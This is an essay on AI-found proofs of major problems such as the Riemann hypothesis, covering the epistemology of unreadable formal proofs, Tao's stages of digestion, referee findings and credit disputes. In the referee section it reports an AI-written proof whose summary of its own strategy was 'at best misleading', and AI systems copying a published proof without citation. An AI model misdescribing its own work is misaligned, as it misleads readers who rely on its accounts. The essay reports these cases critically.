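De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians constantly rely on one another's results, but they think proofs are special because, in principle, anyone can check one without trusting anybody else. In their terms, a proof gives "non-testimonial reasons" to believe a theorem.

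For example, a student may believe that there are infinitely many primes because her teacher says so. Then the teacher shows her Euclid's argument. If we multiply together the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result leaves a remainder of 1 when we divide it by any prime on the list, so its prime factors are not on the list. With 2, 3 and 5 we get 31, which is a new prime. The student no longer needs the teacher's word, and she can pass the argument on to somebody else.

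According to De Toffoli and Duede, proofs have been able to do this because they are intelligible and shareable, meaning that trained people can grasp them and explain them to one another. Trained people can do neither with the Riemann file. A number theorist who accepts the hypothesis because the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the file is in the same position as the student before she saw Euclid's argument.

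In 2021 De Toffoli introduced the term "simil-proof" for a shareable argument that looks like a proof to the experts who have checked it, whether or not it is one. On her account, such an argument can justify a belief even if it later turns out to be wrong, so Kempe's readers were justified in believing the four-color theorem for 11 years. The Riemann file is the opposite case, because it is valid but gives nobody an argument of this kind.

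*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) argues that a proof can be valuable for what people learn from it even if nobody could turn it into a formal proof, and that being formalizable doesn't guarantee this value. Kempe's failed proof of the four color theorem illustrates the first point, since every later proof of the theorem has used his method of swapping colors.

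Duede's earlier paper with Davey is harder to reconcile with the 2026 essay. Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that has never made a mistake about whether a map needs more than four colors. If it approves every case in Appel and Haken's proof, they think we have strong evidence for the theorem but not mathematical knowledge, because nobody knows what the network is doing. But if an AI system writes out a formal proof and a transparent proof checker accepts it, they think we do know the theorem, on purely rational grounds, even if no person could ever read the proof. The Riemann proof fits this description almost exactly. So Duede can consistently call it an "empty triumph" only if there is more to having a proof than knowing that the theorem is true.

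### What is left to trust after rerunning the checker

Anyone can rerun a checker on the Riemann file without taking Alpöge's word, so the file seems to give people a reason to believe the result that doesn't depend on testimony after all. They still have to rely on the formal statement, the checker, the computer and Lean's axioms. Ordinary proofs depend on similar axioms, and a trained person can read the statement. One person could also read a proof checker, which has only a few thousand lines of code, but most mathematicians haven't and rely on the programmers.

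Duede and Davey require the checker to be transparent, which raises the question of who it must be transparent to. Someone who has read a checker's code is in much the same position as Appel and Haken. Someone who has only seen the message that the file passed is relying on other people, as is anyone without a computer powerful enough to run the check.

Reading an ordinary paper also involves a lot of trust. A typical proof in number theory cites dozens of theorems, and few readers have worked through all of their proofs. The Riemann file contains proofs of everything it uses, starting from the axioms. Somebody who reads the definitions and reruns the check therefore relies less on other mathematicians than a careful reader of a journal article does.

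This weakens the part of De Toffoli and Duede's argument about trust, but not the part about intelligibility. Rerunning the program gives a person good reason to believe that a proof exists. But she doesn't learn from it why the zeros of the zeta function lie where they do, and the only argument she can pass on is that she ran the program too.

### Tao's rule for unexplained proofs

Tao proposes, as a practical rule, that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can convincingly show that they are able to give experts a clear, correct and properly attributed talk about it. A proof that no human can properly explain, he writes, "should be viewed as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". He published this in August, three months before the Riemann proof. His view implies that solving a problem has several stages after the proof is verified, including explaining it and,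 for important results, working it into textbooks.

Appel and Haken's proof satisfies the rule because they could explain why their 1,482 patterns were enough, though nobody could have talked an audience through each one. The classification satisfies it if different authors can explain different parts. The Riemann proof probably did not satisfy it on the day it came out, because Alpöge could explain the strategy but not all of the theory. He partly followed the spirit of the rule by holding back the unreadable prose versions.

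The rule makes sense for journals because it protects referees and gives AI companies a reason to explain their results instead of leaving that work to others. It would be a bad rule for deciding whether to release a proof. Because Alpöge released the file, other people were soon able to shorten it and extend the method, which probably brought an explanation closer.

"Incomplete" is also a misleading word for the problem, and "unexplained" would be clearer. Mathematicians normally call a proof incomplete when a step is missing, as in Alessandro Masullo's draft, whose argument is circular. No step is missing from Alpöge's file. If we call both incomplete, a number theorist who wants to use the hypothesis can't tell which one she can rely on.

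Under Tao's rule, a proof could also become incomplete again without any change to the text, for example if the only three people who could explain it died. Specialists in finite simple groups have worried about something similar. Some have spent decades writing a better-organized proof of the classification, partly because the people who know the original well are growing old.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and having its proof

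A person can be sure that a theorem has a proof without seeing any of it. Suppose Vera can color a map with only three colors and wants to convince Sam of this without showing him how. She colors the map and covers every country with a slip of paper. Sam chooses a border, Vera uncovers the two countries on either side, and he sees that their colors differ. She then shuffles the three colors, so that red might become green, covers the map again and lets him choose another border.

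If the map has 100 borders and Vera is cheating, at least one border has the same color on both sides, so Sam has at least a 1% chance of catching her in each round. After 1,000 rounds, her chance of getting away with it is less than one in 20,000. But Sam has only seen pairs of different colors in random order, so he has learned nothing about how to color the map.

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a method of this kind in 1986. Because a formal proof can be translated into a three-colored map, Vera could use the method to convince Sam that she has a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis without showing him any of it. Sam would then know that the hypothesis is true, but nobody would say that he has the proof.

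People who have downloaded the Riemann file are better off than Sam because they can look up any step, shorten the file or search it for ideas. But unlike the student who has learned Euclid's argument, they can't yet explain why the theorem is true. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, writes that the four-color controversy exposed this distinction, because a proof can certify a conclusion without making clear why it holds.

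Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "proof". If everybody talked about checked files and explanations instead, Teller's supporters could agree with De Toffoli and Duede that the Riemann hypothesis has a checked file and that nobody had a full explanation when the file came out. They might still disagree about how much the checker justifies us in believing, but for the Riemann hypothesis that disagreement is small, because so many independent checks gave the same result.

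The choice of word still has practical effects, because when mathematicians call a theorem "proved", they mean both that authors can use it without adding "if it is true" and that students can learn an argument for it. The Riemann hypothesis now meets the first condition but not yet the second. If mathematicians reserve "proof" for arguments that people can follow, they will need another word to let number theorists know that they can rely on theorems like this one. If they also use "proof" for arguments that nobody can follow, students and funders may assume that somebody already understands why the hypothesis is true.

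## Whether people can come to understand an AI proof after it is found

De Toffoli and Duede called the Riemann proof an empty triumph when it was still a file that nobody could explain. Many mathematicians accept that description but think people can shorten the proof, study it and eventually teach it. By early December there was some evidence about whether this is possible.

### Tao's five stages

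Tao divides solving a problem into five stages. He thinks mathematicians have treated only generation (finding a proof) as an explicit goal, because the other stages usually followed.

| Stage | What happens | What goes wrong if proofs arrive too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Somebody finds a proof | Wrong proofs pile up with the right ones |
| Verification | People or programs check it | Proofs wait for someone to vouch for them |
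| Exposition | Someone writes it up clearly | Correct proofs exist that nobody can explain |
| Publication | Referees assess it and others start to use it | Volunteer referees can't keep up |
| Canonicalization | It gets its best proof and enters the textbooks | Even published results stay scattered |

Some of this had begun before the Riemann proof. In August, Tao noted that websites such as the one for Erdős's problems already held dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many were probably correct, but often no expert had volunteered to check them, and several of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to. A few months earlier, according to Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Tao had asked an audience to imagine a solved and verified problem on which no human expert could give a talk. The Riemann proof came close to this in November.

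Tao calls the backlog "proof indigestion", and speeding up one stage doesn't clear it. Suppose AI systems prove 1,000 theorems a year in some field and programs check them all, but people can write readable expositions of only 200, referee 100 and work ten into textbooks. Each year 800 proofs are left without an exposition. If AI systems learn to write good expositions of every proof, 900 a year will wait for referees instead, and textbooks will still gain only ten results.

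Tao thinks the slowest and most valuable stage is canonicalization, which gives a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof" and connects it to related mathematics, as Dedekind did with Kummer's ideal numbers. Tao also points out that AI systems learned mathematics from the textbooks and theories that this work produced.

Better writing might even make a proof harder to learn from. When a person writes a proof, the hard parts usually show in an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls this "natural friction" and thinks it helps readers see where to slow down. An AI system can remove it along with the typos, leaving a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". His example is a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, which Tao covered with frustrated notes as a young man. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through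 such papers, and later he sought them out.

Tao was an exceptionally able reader, and other people may have given up on Bourgain's papers, so Tao's story is a poor argument for writing badly. But he is right that a reader needs to know which steps are hard. Human authors can also describe their false starts, whereas companies usually keep a model's working secret.

### What referees said about AI-written proofs

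First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems, provides good evidence about how well AI systems explain their proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's second round, for which mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The organizers ran four AI systems themselves, without human help during the runs. They then removed the systems' names from the 39 solutions and gave them to 30 expert referees.

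AI systems produced at least one passing solution for seven of the ten problems. A single run of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all ten cost $117, while the most expensive system, which called the same model many times, cost $4,799. For a problem about a randomly disturbed equation, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees.

These passes reveal little about exposition, because the organizers told referees not to mark a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. The referees' comments are more useful, and often noted that a solution explained the routine steps in meticulous detail but hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes justifying a key claim only by "standard arguments". This directs the reader's attention to the wrong places. One referee judged a solution essentially flawless but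 called its summary of its own strategy "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". A proof checker would not have flagged the summary, because the steps were correct.

Citations were often bad too. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had proved that a paper Möbius band, a strip joined end to end with a half-twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. He contributed a variation on this theorem. Two of the systems closely followed his published proof, including its labels, without citing it.

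A problem in probability shows what an AI system can miss even when its mathematics is right. We have some weights that add up to 1, and we keep each one independently with probability p, so on average we keep a total weight of p. The problem is to find every p for which the chance of keeping at least that much is p or more, whatever the weights are. The value p = 0.4 fails because with three equal weights we would need to keep at least two, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

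One system found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved the inequality for p = 1/k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6, which seems to be new. But it did not identify its central tool as a version of a conjecture from the 1980s about groups of numbers with a non-negative sum. A known partial result on that conjecture covers every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. An author who recognized the connection could have proved more, and would have told readers where else to look.

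The referees also praised some of the writing, and thought ChatGPT's exposition of one problem was perhaps slightly better than a typical human solution. But Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, says of AI in Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that "it somehow doesn't write in an honest way". The referees were judging the public models of late May, and companies have released stronger ones since. Even so, Avigad and colleagues found most of OpenAI's October write-ups impenetrable.

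### The Jacobian counterexample explained

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows how much a good explanation can add to a correct result. Anybody could check the three polynomials on the day they appeared, but hardly anybody could see where they came from. Tao soon published a "digestion" on his blog to make the formula less mysterious.

One explanation builds on the cubic equation for s = y + 1/x. For any target (F₁, F₂, F₃), the equation sets this polynomial equal to zero:

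```
P(t) = F₃t³ − 2t² + F₂t − 2F₁
```

One root of P is s, and the slope of P there is 3F₃s² − 4s + F₂. Since F₂ = 2/x + 4s − 3F₃s², the slope equals 2/x.

So a starting point (x, y, z) is really a cubic with one of its roots marked. The marked root is s, and x is 2 divided by the slope there. The map F keeps the cubic and forgets which root had the mark, so starting points that differ only in the mark end up together. (When x is 0, the t³ term vanishes and the marked root has moved off to infinity.)

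This also explains, without a long calculation, why the determinant is constant. If we change the coefficients of a cubic slightly, a root where the slope isn't zero moves slightly and smoothly, so we can follow it and undo F nearby. The slope 2/x is never zero, and the argument also works for a root at infinity because the coefficient −2 is fixed. The determinant is therefore never zero, and a polynomial in complex variables that is never zero must be constant.

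A reader who has followed this can now produce new examples. The cubic with roots 1, 2 and −1 is t³ − 2t² − t + 2, which corresponds to the target (−1, −1, 1). Its slopes at those roots are −2, 3 and 6, so x is −1, 2/3 or 1/3. Working out y and z gives the three starting points:

```
(−1, 2, 9)      (2/3, 1/2, −9/8)      (1/3, −4, 27)
```

F sends all of them to (−1, −1, 1). If understanding is a set of abilities, the explanation has added one, because someone who had only checked the original formula would have found these points much harder to produce.

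### The Riemann proof after two weeks

The first improvement was a shorter, rewritten proof of the same five theorems, which Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted on November 25. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein reports that all six proof checkers he ran on the compact edition accepted it. At one line a second, a person could read the compact edition in 21 hours and the readable one in three and a half days, compared with more than six months for the original.

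A proof with fewer lines isn't always easier to follow, which is presumably why there are two editions. Lean has commands that search for an argument, so a proof that "p and q" implies "q and p" can be a single word:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by tauto
```

The command `tauto` looks for a proof using the basic rules of logic. A proof that uses `tauto` is shorter than one that takes the two halves and swaps them, but a reader learns less from the shorter proof.

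Other people wrote prose accounts. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on November 21, a day after the release, and a 265-page version the next day. He later added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University wrote a 73-page account that, according to McBurnett, states precisely which steps are taken on trust.

Bartosz Naskręcki's map, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and links 107 statements to the Lean code. He also summarizes the proof in three steps, two of which people who know some analysis can already understand.

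The argument studies a sum over prime powers. Give each power of a prime p the weight ln p, so that 8 has weight ln 2 and 9 has weight ln 3, and give every other number the weight 0. Then define:

```
G(y) = Σ weight(n) · (y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y
```

The sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y, and γ is about 0.577. For y = 10, the terms for 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 add up to about 9.114, and G(10) is about 1.861. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of ln 2π, which is about 1.838. At y = 10 that bound is about 0.146, and the actual difference is about 0.023.

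Each zero of the zeta function contributes a wave to G, and the wave's height grows like y^β, where β is the real part of the zero. Suppose we could prove that G never rises above a ceiling that grows like y^0.55. The wave from a zero with real part 0.6 would eventually outgrow that ceiling, unless other waves cancelled it every time, and some calculus rules that out. An upper limit is enough because a wave that swings down must also swing up. If we can prove such a ceiling for every exponent above 1/2, then no zero has a real part above 1/2.

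The other easy step uses a reflection. The zeros come in pairs on either side of 1/2, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6. Since no zero has a real part greater than 1/2, none has a real part less than 1/2.

The hard step is proving the ceiling. The actual proof does this for combinations of such sums over long stretches of y, using chains of theta lifts. Naskręcki's map reports a separate Lean check of the two easy steps, which assumes the ceiling.

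The readable accounts do not fully prove the bound they rely on. Rubinstein deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a "main inequality", reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses, and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, December 2, 2026) builds on Sernau's and Rubinstein's work and gives a short derivation from a bound of the same general kind. Holtz says in the abstract that the paper does not derive one arithmetic estimate. So people can explain why such a bound implies the hypothesis, but these accounts still depend on Lean for the bound itself.

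Number theorists say roughly the same thing. McBurnett reports that Buzzard said a few days after the release that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". On December 1, Jack Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge, gave a talk on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but predicted that reaching "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous.

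An AI proof can be much quicker to understand. Quanta Magazine reported that experts had understood the proof of OpenAI's October theorem about the zeros of the zeta function within two weeks of its release. That proof was written in prose and was far shorter than the Riemann proof.

### When AI writes the explanation too

AI systems did much of this explaining. Claude helped Sernau shorten the proof, drafted Adriazola's account, and, at Rubinstein's direction, wrote his guide with Codex and Gemini. An interactive introduction for the public, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), is credited to "Fable 5.2 at the behest of Casey W. Dunn", a biologist at Yale. Weinreich points out that Tao's digestion of the Jacobian counterexample was itself a report of AI-generated thoughts. He fears that AI will both find and digest proofs, while people only relay messages.

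Whether anybody has learned from an explanation matters more than who wrote it. The cubic with a marked root would explain the Jacobian map equally well whether a person or a machine had thought of it. But when a machine writes an explanation, the text is no longer evidence that somebody understands the proof. Nobody could have understood 17 million lines and written a 164-page guide in a day. Holtz's use of Rubinstein's guide and Sernau's shorter proof in her own work is better evidence of understanding.

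An AI-written explanation can also be wrong, as the referees for First Proof found. One safeguard is to formalize the readable version. In August, Tao published a readable version of a proof of Sendov's conjecture, which says that if all the zeros of a polynomial lie in a disk of radius 1, then each zero is within distance 1 of a point where the derivative is zero. A project listed on Reservoir then formalized Tao's version in Lean. This gives readers more confidence in the version they read, but it isn't a guarantee, since a translation into Lean can silently repair a mistake, and a proof checker can't verify the author's account of the main idea.

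Weinreich's objection would apply even to a perfect AI exposition. He thinks close reading can't substitute for writing a proof yourself, which he calls "an irreplaceable step in developing genuine understanding". He asks mathematicians which work they understand best: what they have read and refereed, what they have sketched on a napkin, or what they have written up.

Most mathematicians would probably answer Weinreich's question by choosing what they have written up. Writing a proof makes an author decide what depends on what, and it exposes gaps that had seemed harmless. But authors have usually also spent months solving the problem, so the question can't separate the effect of writing from the effect of solving. Mathematicians also learn most of the theorems they know by reading, doing exercises and teaching, and others besides Wiles and Taylor understand their proof of Fermat's Last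 Theorem.

Even if Weinreich is right about writing, people can write up a proof that a machine found, as Alpöge has promised to do for the Riemann proof. Weinreich's claim is therefore a stronger objection to letting AI draft the exposition than to letting it find the proof. A mathematician who wants to understand the ceiling for G might do best to write her own account, using Rubinstein's guide as a reference.

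She might not want to. Weinreich says that checking a flood of AI papers "sounds boring", and he expects companies to offer machines to do that too. Lack of interest is unlikely to be a problem for a famous theorem, as the crowd at Thorne's talk suggests, but it is more serious for the hundreds of October results that few people had been waiting for.

### How to tell whether people understand it

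Tao's test is whether the authors can give experts a clear talk. This is a good first test because the audience can ask questions the speaker didn't prepare for. For the Riemann proof, somebody might ask why the chain of theta lifts needs a length of about √X, and what would go wrong with a chain half as long. But a speaker can describe a strategy well while relying on the Lean file for the hardest estimate. Weinreich notes that explaining a paper in full to a skeptical audience often takes a graduate course, so a course would be a harder test than a lecture.

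A substantially different proof would be stronger evidence, because its author has to know which parts of the original matter. A student's thesis that uses the method on a new problem would also be stronger evidence, because it would show that people can pass the ideas on. AI could write much of a thesis too, so examiners would have to rely more on questioning the student in person. Doctoral students usually need several years, so this test is unlikely to produce results soon.

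Proofs by people have often taken years to absorb. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of Thurston's conjecture about three-dimensional spaces in three papers between November 2002 and July 2003. The papers totaled less than 70 pages and left out many details. He lectured on them in the United States and answered questions, but it still took three teams until 2006 to finish detailed accounts, each hundreds of pages long. The Riemann proof is very long, so its readers have to condense it rather than fill in missing details. Judging by how long Perelman's proof took, two weeks is far too soon to say that they have failed to understand it.

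Mathematicians have replaced long, little-read proofs with short ones before. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a proof, about 500 pages long and with a gap, of what became Abel's theorem about equations of degree five. Most mathematicians ignored it. Abel's later proof was six pages long. In 1984 Louis de Branges proved the Bieberbach conjecture, a limit on how fast certain functions can grow, in a book-length manuscript that few people wanted to read. A seminar in Leningrad worked through it within months, and de Branges published a 16-page version the next year.

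Attempts to understand a proof can also fail. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted about 500 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture, a statement about adding whole numbers. Few number theorists could follow them. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix announced that they had found a serious gap. Mochizuki disagreed, but years later most of the field still did not accept the proof. Mathematicians who spent a year studying the papers risked finding only a mistake.

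Readers of the Riemann proof don't run that risk, because Lean has already checked that the argument works. They can also look up any step and ask an AI system about it at any hour. If specialists still can't teach the proof of the ceiling after as many years as Perelman's readers needed, that will be good evidence for De Toffoli and Duede's view. Number theorists who need the theorem might still find the file useful, but it would be hard to keep calling it raw material.

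## Who gets the credit when an AI finds the proof

Mathematicians haven't agreed on who should get the credit for proving the Riemann hypothesis, although number theorists can already use the result. Alpöge, Claude, Anthropic and the people whose ideas went into the proof all have some claim to the credit.

Mathematicians have dealt with disputed credit before. In 1948 Atle Selberg found a new formula about prime numbers. Paul Erdős heard about it and used it to prove that there is always a prime between n and 1.01n once n is large enough, and that the same holds for any other multiplier above 1. Selberg combined the two results into a new proof of the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes up to any size. The two men couldn't agree on how to publish it. Selberg then found a way to avoid using Erdős's step, each published his own paper in 1949, and Selberg won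 a Fields Medal the next year. Decades later mathematicians still disagreed about whether Erdős had received the credit he deserved, but they had long been studying the proof and teaching it to students.

The quarrel between Selberg and Erdős, who never wrote a paper together, hurt them more than it hurt number theory. AI makes credit harder to assign, because models often reproduce ideas from the papers they were trained on without citing them, whereas the two men could each say where an idea had come from.

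### What OpenAI owed to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof built on a method that Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Most researchers in the area simulated fluids on computers and then proved that errors in the simulation didn't matter. According to Quanta Magazine, Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation introduced techniques that need no computer. By 2023 the two had used a rough outside force to make a version of the Euler equations blow up.

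They built the flow in layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution that needs only a smooth force, and infinitely many layers together produce the singularity. But infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one, and the official prize problem requires a smooth force. A sum of waves shows the difficulty:

```
sin(4x)/2 + sin(16x)/4 + sin(64x)/8 + ...
```

The heights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so the total stays between −1 and 1. But the slopes of the separate waves reach 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total is so jagged that it has no slope at any point. If the heights are 1/8, 1/64, 1/512 and so on instead, the slopes shrink, but the second derivatives grow as the slopes did before. To control every derivative at once, the heights have to shrink much faster, for example as 1/2, 1/16, 1/512 and 1/65,536.

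Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa already had layers that produced a singularity. The remaining problem was to find layers whose total force is smooth, which Alpöge and Buckmaster did for the Euler equations and OpenAI's agents did for Navier–Stokes. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story.

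OpenAI's original announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), named Navier, Stokes and a mathematician who had worked on the problem in 1934. It did not name two Spanish mathematicians, whom the company credited in a correction two days later, according to Público's *OpenAI rectifica y cita las contribuciones de dos matemáticos españoles* (2026). On the same day as the correction, the European Mathematical Society noted in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that OpenAI's paper cites the two Spaniards and Fan Zheng, and that its strategy is closely related to theirs.

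The two men complained less than other people did on their behalf. Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock" (*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta that it would have been nice to finish the problem themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster. According to Diario de León's *Los matemáticos españoles celebran el reconocimiento de OpenAI* (2026), both welcomed OpenAI's correction and said they had had no contact with the company.

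Others were much angrier. Efim Zelmanov, one of the Fields medallists who signed the September declaration, accused OpenAI of academic plunder to build excitement for its stock market debut. He said this in an interview with a Chinese newspaper, which also appears in 虎嗅网's *25名顶尖数学家炮轰AI巨头“抢成果* (2026). Live Science used a similar phrase, *'Predatory behavior'*, as the title of its report on a panel of mathematicians who discussed the proof in Heidelberg on September 15.

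"Plunder" is too strong for what OpenAI did with the published papers. Mathematicians publish so that other people can build on their work, and they expect a citation in return. Leaving the two names out of the announcement was a fault, especially since far more people read the news than a paper's references, but OpenAI corrected it quickly. "Plunder" would fit much better if OpenAI had used somebody's unpublished drafts, which is the other part of the dispute.

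### The race with Buckmaster and Alpöge

OpenAI agrees that a rumor started its work on the problem. On September 1 the company heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, and it set a new model to work on all the open ones. It later realized that the rumor was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had solved the problem for the Euler equations but not for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's agents had their proof by September 5.

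Buckmaster had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, throughout the project. He asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them and says he got no answer. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. It added that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products could have helped improve its models, though this was unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that a day later OpenAI told the New York Times it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system. OpenAI may have checked its records in the meantime, but outsiders can't tell. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises a wider question of trust, since many scientists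 now use these companies' tools for unpublished research.

Buckmaster was also suspicious because OpenAI's proof uses a smooth outside force, and he knew of almost nobody else who was trying that. OpenAI says it assigned the four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a force, to different groups of agents. Scientific American reports that the proof follows a method similar to the pair's. This similarity is weak evidence of copying, because both teams could have learned the method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

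Buckmaster and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, also disagree about what was said in a call between them on September 6. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives both accounts. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice wanted Alpöge's name removed and that, when Buckmaster threatened to go public, Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career. Bubeck denies ever trying to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and that he remarked this would be simpler if Alpöge didn't work for Anthropic. He has apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career.

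Bubeck had begun by offering Alpöge and Buckmaster "all the academic accolades" for the result, though neither had seen the proof. A company can decline credit, but it can't make someone the author of an argument they have never read. If Buckmaster had spent months rewriting the proof, he would have earned credit for explaining it, but not for finding it.

Tao's complaint holds whichever account is right. In a post that appears in Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, he wrote that a mere rumor can now prompt a massive AI effort to solve a problem before the people working on it have finished. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas, which would "reverse centuries of traditions of open science". OpenAI said a similar effort would have cost a customer about $15 million, so few university researchers could compete. The European Mathematical Society congratulated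 OpenAI but called it a major problem that the model was not generally available.

### The committee on Yang–Mills

OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists led to a calmer dispute. The outside committee accepted the proof but, in the same assessment, criticized how OpenAI had credited earlier human work. So a committee could be satisfied that OpenAI had added something important to mathematics and still object to how it gave credit.

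Mathematicians had worked on the same limit for decades. In the 1980s, for example, Tadeusz Bałaban wrote a long series of papers about what happens to the theory in a finite box as the grid becomes finer. The papers are notoriously hard to read, and few people know them well. Only someone who knows this kind of work can tell which steps of a proof are new, so a company that releases a proof without consulting such experts is likely to get the credit wrong, even if it means well.

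The two disputes call for different remedies. Specialists can tell whether a proof draws on published papers by comparing texts, as the Yang–Mills committee could, and a company can ask them to do this before the announcement. If a proof draws on someone's private drafts, it may contain no trace that a reader would recognize. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation of how OpenAI's work began. TNW suggests that investigators would need, among other things, the agents' logs and the terms under which the pair had used Codex.

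### Who did what in the Riemann proof

Alpöge was unusually frank about how much of the Riemann proof he owed to Claude, and to an earlier result from OpenAI, his employer's main rival. Together with what people have found out since, his account suggests roughly this division of the work:

| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| The method of repeated roots, for polynomials | Sergei Stepanov |
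| The theory of theta lifts | Number theorists, over several decades |
| An argument for whole numbers that resembled Stepanov's | An OpenAI model, in October |
| Steering the work toward a harder setting | Alpöge |
| The length of the chain of lifts, and much of the later work | Claude |
| The library and the formal definition of the zeta function | Mathlib's volunteers |
| The model | Anthropic |

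Alpöge plays down his share of the discovery, but he works for the company that makes Claude, and praise for Claude is good for its business. That weakens the usual reason for believing someone who claims little credit, which is that people tend to exaggerate their own share. Bubeck had a similar interest when he told Alpöge that OpenAI's model had solved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input". OpenAI's own announcement describes people choosing the problems, moving agents between problems, and using Codex to pass the best ideas from each group to the others. Bubeck also says that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so these people were managing the search rather than contributing mathematics. Alpöge's guidance was more mathematical, but how much it mattered is still unclear.

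The table treats credit as a record of who did what, but credit is also a reward that helps people get jobs, grants and prizes. A record of the proof that left out Claude would be false. Rewarding Claude makes much less sense, because Claude isn't applying for a job. Many arguments about whether an AI "deserves credit" confuse the record with the reward.

### The Leiden Declaration and publishers' rules

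The main statement of principle so far is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, it grew out of a meeting of about 60 researchers and policymakers at Leiden University in 2025. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed. Four of its recommendations to individual mathematicians bear directly on credit:

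- **Authorship.** "Credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans", and mathematicians should not give either to automated systems.
- **Responsibility.** The human authors alone answer for the correctness of the argument and for the citations, even if a machine produced them.
- **Attribution.** Because AI tools are bad at citing sources, authors have to make an extra effort to find the work that made a result possible. If they can't, they should say so in the paper.
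- **Disclosure.** Papers should have a section that lists the tools and computing resources the authors used.

The clause on authorship is there because readers need a person who will answer for the paper, and because an AI model's output may hide the work of the many people it depends on. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden who helped write the declaration, is most concerned about mathematicians whose work companies use without consent to develop AI.

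The disclosure clause keeps the historical record accurate despite the authorship clause. A paper on the Riemann proof could name Alpöge as its only author and explain in the disclosure section what Claude did. That would record Claude's contribution without rewarding Claude for it. The record would be accurate only if mathematicians were honest about their use of AI. Tao thinks it is essential to avoid a situation in which they use it secretly because they fear criticism from their colleagues.

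Publishers had adopted similar rules earlier. In 2023 the preprint server arXiv told authors not to list AI language tools as authors, and to take full responsibility for everything in a paper they sign, however they produced it. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, agreed, reasoning that an AI tool can't be responsible for a paper. These rules would have stopped Claude from signing a Riemann paper, but they would also have made Alpöge, if he signed one, answer for arguments he hadn't mastered. He released the Lean file without a paper, which avoided this problem at least until he has learned the proof.

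The rules fit company authorship less well. The European Mathematical Society describes the Navier–Stokes paper as authored by OpenAI. A company can correct an error or be sued over one, so it can take a kind of responsibility that a model can't. But the Leiden working group wanted results to have specific authors, and a reader with a question about a lemma needs a person to answer it.

### The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize

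The Clay Mathematics Institute has to decide who gets credit because it has promised $1 million for a solution to each of its problems. Before it awards a prize, the solution must appear in a recognized publication, two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. The institute's advisers also consider whether the solution depends crucially on insights that someone published earlier. If it does, they may recommend recognizing that person in the prize citation or giving them part of the prize.

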